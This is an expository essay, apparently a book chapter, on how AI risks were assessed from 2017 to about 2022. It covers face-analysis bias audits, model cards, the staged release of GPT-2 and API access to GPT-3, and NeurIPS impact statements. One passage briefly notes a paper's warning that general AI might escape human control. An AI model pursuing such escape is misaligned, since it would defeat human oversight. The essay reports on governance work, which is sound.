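In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled a face as male or female. None of the companies gave the software's accuracy on a standard benchmark in its documentation. A 2012 study had already found that face recognition systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested nine sex-classification programs and found that all of them were less accurate for women. The agency used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

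In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that the usual test sets hid part of the problem. In two leading sets, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They then ran the portraits through the three companies' programs and calculated their error rates for each group.

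| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was 94 per cent accurate overall, but about 56 of its roughly 80 mistakes were on darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the people in the test. Reporting error rates separately by sex and by skin type would still have understated the problem. The error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women.

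Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. They repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and about a fifth of the members had lighter skin. The same pattern appeared, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. The comparison does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors, because the training data, which the companies did not disclose, may also have lacked the facial shapes or hairstyles common among these women.

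All three companies released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. At Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, it was 31 per cent. The companies named in the first audit could evidently fix much of the problem quickly, and Amazon's result suggests that publicity contributed more to the improvement than general progress in the technology did.

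### Harm from weak systems

The ImageNet team has made a version of the argument that early systems were too weak to need assessing. In its 2021 announcement, the team said that object recognition barely worked when the project began, so the problem then was to collect enough labelled pictures. It suggested that fairness and privacy became pressing once the technology had entered daily life.

This account is fair for the labels, which could do little damage through programs that were poor at recognising images. It is less convincing for the photographs, because anyone could download them whether or not the programs worked. They were a hazard from the day they went online, and the risk grew as better face search engines made it easier to identify the women in them.

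The harm from face analysis came from the programs' inaccuracy. A more capable program would have made fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women, and the mistakes mattered because companies were selling the programs despite them. The division of labour between inventors and users does not explain the lack of published tests either, since Microsoft and IBM built these programs and supplied them to customers themselves.

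Neither audit measured how much harm people suffered. A wrong guess about someone's sex may do no harm in a photo album. Buolamwini and Gebru were more concerned about related uses, such as the police face recognition networks that then covered at least 117 million Americans, where a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation. Prabhu and Birhane showed that a stranger could identify women in the pictures, but they did not report a case of blackmail. The two cases are good evidence that weak systems can need assessing. They do not rule out the narrower claim that systems of this period could not have caused the kind of catastrophe physicists and biologists had feared.

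### Datasheets and model cards

The main remedy researchers proposed was better documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru, Kate Crawford and colleagues, lists questions for anyone who publishes a dataset to answer: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, whether the people in it consented, what uses would be unsuitable and who will maintain it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, proposed similar documentation for trained models. A model card describes a model's intended uses, training and test data, ethical concerns and known limits. It also reports test results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, as the Gender Shades audit had done. Developers of large models later expanded model cards into longer reports called system cards.

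These documents address a weakness in the division of labour, because a buyer can learn from a good card what was in the training data. But a card is not a complete risk assessment. If ImageNet's makers had filled in a datasheet in 2009, they would have had to write that nobody in the pictures had consented, but they could still have published the dataset. A datasheet sets no limit on what is acceptable and gives nobody the power to refuse publication. Developers could likewise report an error rate of 35 per cent for darker-skinned women in a model card without saying whether that was too high for the model to be sold. The card has an ethics section where developers should try to identify who might be harmed, and how likely and how large the harm would be, but they may write that they do not know.

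Prabhu and Birhane proposed a similar document, the dataset audit card, but they also wanted large image datasets to go before compulsory review boards, which could have rejected them.

### How developers fill in the cards

Model cards became common on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share trained models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Only 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had such a section. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the template's standard text in place. Some others only referred the reader to another card. That left 9,668 cards with any real content about risk, about 2 per cent of the total.

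Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96 per cent were exact duplicates of another. After removing the repeats, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards, from which they compiled a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. Copying can be reasonable, since many developers adjust someone else's model and the original warnings may still apply, but a copied section does not describe what the adjustment changed.

Between October 2022 and July 2024, the number of model cards grew fourteenfold, while the number with real content about risk little more than doubled. These figures count every card equally, however many people use the model, so they describe the typical uploaded model better than the model a typical person uses.

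Even original text is often too vague to act on. Some developers warned only that a model "makes mistakes". *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found the same problem in advice on reducing risk, where developers often told users to take "appropriate" measures without naming any. In *RiskRAG* (2025), developers who helped design a tool for writing better cards said they usually concentrated on the technical parts and often overlooked the risk section.

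To see which harms the cards leave out, Rao and colleagues compared them with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Bias and toxic output made up 44 per cent of the risks that developers mentioned and 27 per cent of the incidents. Technical failures made up 37 per cent of mentions and 24 per cent of incidents. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud and political disinformation, made up only 4 per cent of mentions but 22 per cent of incidents. Privacy and security made up 3 per cent of mentions and 8 per cent of incidents.

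News reports are an uneven measure of harm because journalists are more likely to notice a scam than a slow loss of jobs. Rao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the entries, and its sorting matched that of human readers for 84 per cent of a sample of 50 risks. Errors at that rate could change the smaller differences but are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in misuse.

Developers can test a model for bias or error before publishing it, but misuse depends on what other people do with it. One model card for a video generator listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces" but not what people might do with them. The incident database includes a case in which fraudsters used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

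## GPT-2 and GPT-3: language models held back over misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that began as a non-profit, withheld a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The model had been trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and could continue any text a user gave it by predicting one word after another. In one published sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who came across a small valley while exploring the mountains.

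OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It also mentioned failures, including cases where GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water.

### OpenAI's reasons

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, uses public documents and 42 interviews with AI researchers, held between 2019 and 2021, to reconstruct the decision to withhold GPT-2. The interviews are better evidence of how people reasoned than of how many in the field agreed with them.

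OpenAI's staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018, and some people urged them not to release it before the US elections that November. A senior member of the company told Shevlane about sitting in an airport that winter generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and sending colleagues samples that had come out well on the first try. In January 2019, researchers at Google described a related method and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff expected others to release such models in the normal way and wanted to raise the question of misuse first.

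In a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, academics and staff mainly from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. OpenAI wrote in its charter that year that it expected to publish less because of safety concerns.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code, although researchers at the time usually shared such things with their papers. OpenAI named four kinds of misuse it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

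### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched to what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions while watching for misuse.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Evidence OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own experiments with the model |
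| May | 355 million | Early public use of the smallest version, and the ability of other groups to build something similar |
| August | 774 million | First survey of readers, early tests of detection, and monitoring of online forums |
| November | 1.5 billion | Second survey of readers, a better detector, and no strong evidence of misuse |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. They gave it the opening of a real *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each version they tested, and picked the three or four most readable. In August, in the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones. The company said this result made it more cautious about releasing language models.

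Picking the best samples hides how bad the others are, so Kreps and McCain repeated the work with an automatic process. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was only 0.19, OpenAI felt more inclined to release the largest version. But a small increase does not show that 6.72 was low enough to be safe. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases.

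OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version and 74 per cent for the largest; random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. By November OpenAI had a detector about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version.

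Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are genuine. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least that accurate.

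To look for actual misuse, OpenAI divided possible attackers into three groups: amateurs, programmers who could build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded organisations such as state agencies. It then monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code.

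Monitoring the forums provided good evidence about amateurs but little about state agencies, which Solaiman and colleagues considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### A partial assessment

OpenAI's work had several features of a formal risk assessment. OpenAI named hazards, studied them with several methods, left a public record and had the power to refuse release. But it did not estimate the probability or severity of any harm. In May, for example, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher for the 355-million-parameter version than for the smallest and substantially lower than for the largest, but did not say how high the risk was for any of them.

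OpenAI did not set a criterion for releasing GPT-2 in advance. When it released a version in May, it listed factors it had considered, including how easily people could produce coherent text, how soon others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped the release. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the largest version, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse would do so.

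Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They found that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI reported this in November and released the largest version anyway. The decision may have been reasonable, since being able to write propaganda with a model does not mean that anyone will. But without a criterion for release, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had weighed the finding against other considerations or would have gone ahead regardless.

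Releasing GPT-2 in stages helped OpenAI estimate how likely misuse was, because the smaller versions served as a trial for the larger ones. ImageNet had been released without such a trial. But the trial could have led OpenAI to underestimate the risk of the larger versions. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text became more coherent, so people might have ignored the smaller versions simply because their text was poor.

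In April 2019 a member of the policy team alarmed a colleague by saying that the staff were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. In November, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the field urgently needed principled ways to weigh benefits against harms before publication.

### Hype, openness and rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. One joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had improved on the previous record by 0.8 on a test using Wikipedia articles. The test measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On another test, though, GPT-2 had cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Neither figure is much evidence of risk, which depended on what people could do with the text GPT-2 generated.

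Shevlane explains that the charge of hype was hard to answer because a powerful new capability is a reason for both concern and scientific credit, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also seems to be praising it. OpenAI was raising capital in 2019, and it had briefed journalists before most researchers could use even the small version. This made the suspicion reasonable, but the internal discussions Shevlane describes suggest the concern was also real.

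A second complaint was that OpenAI had shut out the people best able to study the model. It gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions, while everyone else had to wait. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered his group only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version. The group wanted to change how the model chose its words, which the demonstration did not allow. So they built their own model, Grover, which wrote fake news, and adapted it to recognise machine-written articles. The adapted version was 92 per cent accurate on text from Grover models.

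Zellers thought the greatest danger was that attackers would eventually build better models while researchers had no defence ready. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed that open testing was the way to find out what a model could do, but pointed out that by the time everyone has established that a published model is dangerous, it is too late to withhold it.

Other critics said that preventing misuse was a job for governments, or that holding models back was pointless. One doctoral student in Canada thought that most research, including their own, could do harm, but that someone else would do the work if they stopped. Earlier papers had left out risk because of the same view that misuse was someone else's responsibility, but these researchers openly admitted the risk.

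OpenAI's defenders saw the GPT-2 release as practice for stronger models, so their argument did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. The senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that if the field did not begin to change its habits while doing so seemed like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. Laboratories could learn how to share a model with outside testers, look for misuse and talk to rivals while mistakes would still do little harm.

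This defence gives no guidance on which models to withhold, because almost any model could serve as a rehearsal. Repeated warnings about models that turn out to be harmless might also lead people to ignore a later warning. Still, the lack of observed harm from GPT-2 does not refute the defence, which never depended on GPT-2 causing harm.

### When publication helps attackers

Part of the dispute was over a factual question, whether publishing a model gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would prevent misuse. Critics of OpenAI often borrowed their answer from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether the same reasoning holds for AI.

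They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could use it once it was published. Publication helps attackers most when they can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. A state laboratory might need only the idea behind GPT-2, or nothing at all. A spammer who can program but can't afford to train a large model gains most from the weights.

Defenders also need to be able to use the knowledge, and publication helps them little if they would have had it anyway. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. The table compares a software flaw with GPT-2 on the main points, using OpenAI's findings as well as Shevlane and Dafoe's discussion of text generators.

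| Question | Software flaw | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | States perhaps, but few amateurs or small groups |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | The software's maker may not know about the flaw | Large platforms such as Facebook employ people who could build such a model |
| Does a good defence exist? | A correction usually removes the flaw completely | Detectors make mistakes, and attackers can adapt to them |
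| Can the defence spread easily? | Automatic updates can deliver it | Many websites must adopt it, and readers must become more suspicious |

A software company can often correct a flaw in its code within weeks, but people misusing GPT-2 would exploit readers' habit of trusting fluent writing. That habit is useful, and readers who learn to doubt everything will also doubt true reports. Detection may not solve the problem. When Grover's developers used their detector to remove the articles it recognised as machine-written, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

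Shevlane asked Zellers whether releasing 1,000 machine guns together with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed it would not, but replied that researchers should still be able to study the guns to make better vests. His reply is a better argument for giving researchers access than for publishing weights for everyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which may be worth some loss of security. Their questions also don't give a numerical estimate of how much a publication helps attackers or defenders. For GPT-2's weights, most of the answers indicate that publication helped attackers more than defenders,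 but the lack of visible misuse suggests that it didn't help them much.

They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that a researcher should choose the policy he or she would want the whole field to follow. This is a sensible way to set a common rule, but it does not help a laboratory whose rivals are already breaking it.

### The replications

OpenAI's plan could work only as long as nobody else published a similar model. The first similar model, Grover, appeared in May 2019. Its makers also held back their largest version, but they published the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Zellers, one of the makers, checked the applicants by searching for their names on Google.

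In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the work and used computing time worth roughly $43,000, which Google gave him free. Members of OpenAI called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but he still meant to release it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, and that it mattered more whether laboratories could take their time over a risky model without others mocking or undercutting them. This persuaded Leahy not to release his model, which later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

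Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of GPT-2's full size on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that none was yet public. It performed almost as well as the original. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, and the first had turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, which let users specify the style of the text.

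Google helped partly for commercial reasons. It rents out computers that run on its own chips, and a well-known model trained on them was good advertising. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA, which makes rival chips, published code for training an even larger model but kept the weights private, which a member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity.

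Several other companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs each said they would not release a larger model before OpenAI did, although AI21 thought the danger was overstated. Shevlane suggests that companies found restraint easier than universities did because they review papers internally and managers can block publication. If so, the way companies are organised sometimes helped risk assessment, although managers can use the same power to suppress a paper for worse reasons.

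Shevlane calls the plan a partial success. It delayed the free availability of a model like the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. But the restrictions also encouraged some of the copying, because both Zellers's group and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get the access they needed.

When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete test case. The senior member of the company admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. By then, even if Cornell or Middlebury had found something worrying, withholding the model could hardly have protected anyone, because attackers could download a comparable one elsewhere.

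### GPT-3 and access through a service

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could do many tasks from a description and an example or two. Given the instruction "Translate English to French", the French for "sea otter" and then the word "cheese", it was supposed to answer "fromage". Readers generally could not tell the fake news articles it wrote from real ones.

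OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not publish the weights. In June it announced that customers could instead send requests to the model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI could examine the text going in and coming out, vet developers before they built products on the model, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. The rules banned certain malicious uses and required a person to oversee some applications.

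This gave OpenAI much finer control than staged release had. It could only withhold or publish each version of GPT-2, and it could not take a version back once published. With GPT-3, it could permit a writing aid but refuse a spam generator, and change the rules if an unexpected misuse appeared. Outside researchers could test the model without receiving a copy, which eased the earlier conflict between letting others study a model and keeping it secret. But they could not examine the weights freely, and they depended on OpenAI for access to the product they were assessing.

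The service also made money. It began in early 2020 as a way for OpenAI's staff to use the model, and they soon saw that it could become a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. A company that sells access to a model must stop customers from copying it, so profit and caution were both reasons to keep the weights private. It is hard to tell how much each contributed.

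The service could work as a safeguard only if attackers had no free alternative, and the cost of training made one less likely. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, although researchers at Salesforce estimated $250,000 for the original. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. It was also too large for a single processor, so engineers had to divide it among many machines.

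Leahy tried again, this time with a group of volunteers called EleutherAI. He now favoured publication, because he thought researchers needed to understand such models before more dangerous ones arrived. Google could not provide enough computing time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, offered its machines, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed them. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group published a model with 20 billion weights, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size.

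High costs only delay replication, and only while the organisations that can afford it keep their models private, as most did in 2020 and 2021. AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere sold access to similar models under similar rules, and DeepMind kept its model for research. Even so, one member of OpenAI said that cost gave GPT-3 only tiny protection, lasting a year at best.

### Control over release

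Assessing a model's risks can prevent harm only while someone can still act on the result. OpenAI could do so for about half a year with GPT-2 and for much longer with GPT-3. This control did not improve the assessment itself. OpenAI still chose the rules and judged whether it had followed them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who could test a model before its full release, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

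A developer can also lose control of a model through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened. The time available for assessment therefore depends on security as well as cost.

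Developers who publish a model's weights in 2026 deliberately give up this control, so they have to assess the risks before release. They need to test both the model itself and versions retrained for harmful purposes, like those the Middlebury researchers made from GPT-2. After release, outsiders can examine an open-weight model more closely than they could through a service like GPT-3's. If they find a serious danger, they can only warn people and work on defences.

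## The NeurIPS impact statements and ethics review

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section in which authors discuss the work's possible effects on society. The organisers also recruited specialists to review papers that raised ethical concerns. The conference had influence over researchers because it could reject their papers, and most machine learning researchers needed to publish there or at a similar conference.

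### The proposal to use peer review

Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed such a rule in *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), written for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their research but left out harms, such as threats to privacy, democracy and jobs. Peer reviewers already helped decide which papers were published, so they could require authors to describe both. Hecht and colleagues hoped that authors who had to describe harms would choose different projects, study ways to reduce the harms and support government action against them.

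The organisers of NeurIPS took up the idea after complaints about papers at their 2019 conference. One organiser told Shevlane, whose thesis also covers the conference rules, that the previous year's committee had said the problem really needed dealing with. The organiser gave the example of a program that generated a picture of a face from a voice recording. A well-known ethics researcher had called it transphobic on Twitter. Critics on Twitter also attacked a program that guessed whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication, and could alter politicians' faces to look more like those in one or the other.

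### Who wrote, who flagged and who decided

Authors wrote the statement and put it at the end of the paper, outside the eight-page limit. If their work was very theoretical or general, they could write that a statement was not applicable. The ordinary reviewers, or the area chair who supervised them, could flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then read the paper and gave advice, but the conference organisers made the decision. The organisers found these reviewers through a conference on fairness and accountability and through companies' ethics teams. In 2020, the ethics reviewers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted.

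The instructions were short and somewhat confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds. The two policies are compatible because a poor statement is different from harmful research, but an author could reasonably wonder whether admitting a harm would count against the paper.

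The organisers deliberately left open which harms mattered and expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents. They did not ask authors to estimate how likely or severe a harm was, so even a careful statement was not a formal risk assessment.

### What authors wrote

Most authors complied. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), collected the statements from all 1,898 papers published at the 2020 conference and found that 185, or 10 per cent, had in effect opted out. The rate was 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning and 25 per cent for theoretical papers. Most theorists therefore included some kind of statement, although they could easily have excused themselves.

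The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. The GPT-3 statement raised the average for papers on language processing from 223 words to 340.

Ashurst and colleagues searched the statements for certain words to see whether authors discussed harms as well as benefits. Words similar to "positive" appeared in 90 per cent of statements, words similar to "negative" in 80 per cent, and words similar to "limitation" in 37 per cent. The researchers call this measure crude. A sentence about police surveillance may contain no synonym of "negative", and an author may use "negative" in a technical sense.

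Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30 per cent of statements, usually as a benefit. Bias or fairness appeared in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent, and employment and misinformation in 6 per cent each. Some authors described only benefits, while others added a brief warning at the end, for example that armies might use the method.

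Few statements were specific enough to help someone assess a risk. About 64 per cent mentioned who might be affected, but many of these named only a broad field such as healthcare. Only 10 per cent mentioned when the effects might occur, and most of these only distinguished immediate effects from later ones. Twenty-four per cent indicated who should act to prevent harm.

Even so, earlier papers discussed harms far less often. Of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the latest from 2019, only two mentioned a possible harm. The samples and measures differ, but those differences can't explain most of so large a gap. More powerful technology can't explain it either, because most papers in 2020 used much the same methods as those from 2019. The requirement changed what authors wrote within a year, which is good evidence that earlier papers left out harms in large part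 because no rule required authors to discuss them.

It is harder to tell whether the requirement changed what researchers thought. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one. More than 75 per cent believed the statements had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the task had made them reflect on their work.

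Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. But the short time authors spent is consistent with their short statements. When asked what would have helped, 92 per cent of respondents wanted examples, which suggests that some of the weak statements came from uncertainty about what NeurIPS wanted.

### Which papers the ethics reviewers saw

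NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers in 2020. It sent thirteen to ethics review and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. NeurIPS accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, which they did, and rejected one because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. A separate datasets track, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

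Whether a paper reached an ethics reviewer depended heavily on who read it first. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. That was more agreement than chance would produce, since committees flagging that many papers at random would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average.

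The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another on about 26 per cent of the papers that two of them read. Both saw an ethical issue in about 39 per cent, and neither did in about 35 per cent. Some of the flagged papers had no ethical problem, and reviewers had flagged them for plagiarism, which was not part of ethics review, or for presenting their results poorly.

Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions by keyword and found papers that reviewers had missed. Some dealt with surveillance or with generating faces and voices. Others used datasets that their makers had withdrawn for ethical reasons, including Tiny Images.

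Clearer instructions might have produced more referrals. In the same year, NAACL, a language-processing conference, gave its reviewers a list of ethical questions to consider for each paper. The reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 papers in the main track, or 8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at NeurIPS. But language papers are often closer to practical use, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

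### The limits of reviewing papers

Shevlane argues that ethics review at conferences could do little about the risks that had motivated Hecht and colleagues. He gives four reasons and traces them all to the system of publishing and reviewing papers that the organisers had built on.

A single paper is usually the wrong unit for assessing the risks of research. Backpropagation, a method for adjusting a neural network's weights, became widely known through a paper published in 1986. Nearly all modern AI depends on it, but its importance became clear only after researchers had combined it with other techniques and much faster computers. A reviewer in 1986 could not have linked it to fake news or face recognition. Most NeurIPS papers also contribute general methods, and fewer than 20 per cent of those at the 2019 conference were classed as applications.

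Reviewing papers one at a time can miss a large risk even if every judgement is correct. Suppose 1,000 papers each raise the chance of some disaster by 1 in 100,000, and reviewers reject any paper that raises it by more than 1 in 10,000. Every paper passes, but together they raise the chance by about 1 in 100. A limit strict enough to prevent this would exclude all 1,000 papers, including the most useful. In practice, nobody could calculate each paper's share, because the effect of one method depends on what others add to it.

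Asking authors to discuss only their own paper can also lead them to leave out larger concerns. In a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading machine learning conference, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and that such a system might escape human control. After a reviewer asked them to address the implications of their specific paper, they deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

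One researcher who defended the statements on Twitter conceded that a single paper might be the wrong scale for considering impact, but feared that most people would not think about the effects of their work unless some part of the scientific process required it. When Shevlane attended a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2020, most attendees seemed to care about it already. This is a good reason to require reflection, but it does not show that a statement about one paper is a reliable guide to risk.

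**Authors avoid controversy.** An academic told Shevlane that nobody wants a paper rejected because a reviewer disagrees with its opinion about ethics. Authors therefore chose safe topics. Those working on faster training methods, for example, wrote that these might reduce carbon emissions, without considering whether that was likely. Several people also told him that company lawyers and publicity staff would check statements, in case a journalist turned an admission into a headline.

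The GPT-3 paper described the model's dangers at length and still won a best paper award. But OpenAI had publicised its worries about language models since 2019, so its openness is a poor guide to what a student would risk disclosing in a first paper. NeurIPS (2026) has tried to encourage disclosure by telling reviewers that they should generally reward authors, not punish them, for being open about possible harm.

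Rejection is too blunt a way to deal with risky papers. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are, roughly speaking, the best ones, because they do the most to make AI more capable. NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a prize, for example, though OpenAI had delayed publishing it for fear of speeding up the field. A conference that rejected such papers would defeat its own purpose, and if it rejected half of all submissions on ethical grounds, researchers would stop submitting to it.

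Rejection may also come too late, since many authors have already put their papers online. Even a journal that withholds a paper before it is public cannot stop other researchers from publishing the same result. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a Nazi atomic bomb, helped arrange for the *Physical Review* to register papers on nuclear fission but delay printing them. A French team then published the key result in *Nature*.

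The organisers replied that they had never meant ethics review to filter papers. Bengio and colleagues describe it as educational, and conditional acceptance gave them an option between accepting and rejecting a paper. One of the eight conditionally accepted papers presented a method for identifying chess players from their style of play. The chairs worried that similar methods could identify people from other behaviour, such as their writing. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying the risk, although their introduction had presented the work as a step towards general tools for identifying people. NeurIPS accepted the paper with its method unchanged.

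In other cases, ethics reviewers went beyond new wording and recommended further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. These changes could reduce a risk, whereas an extra paragraph mainly shows that the authors have thought about it.

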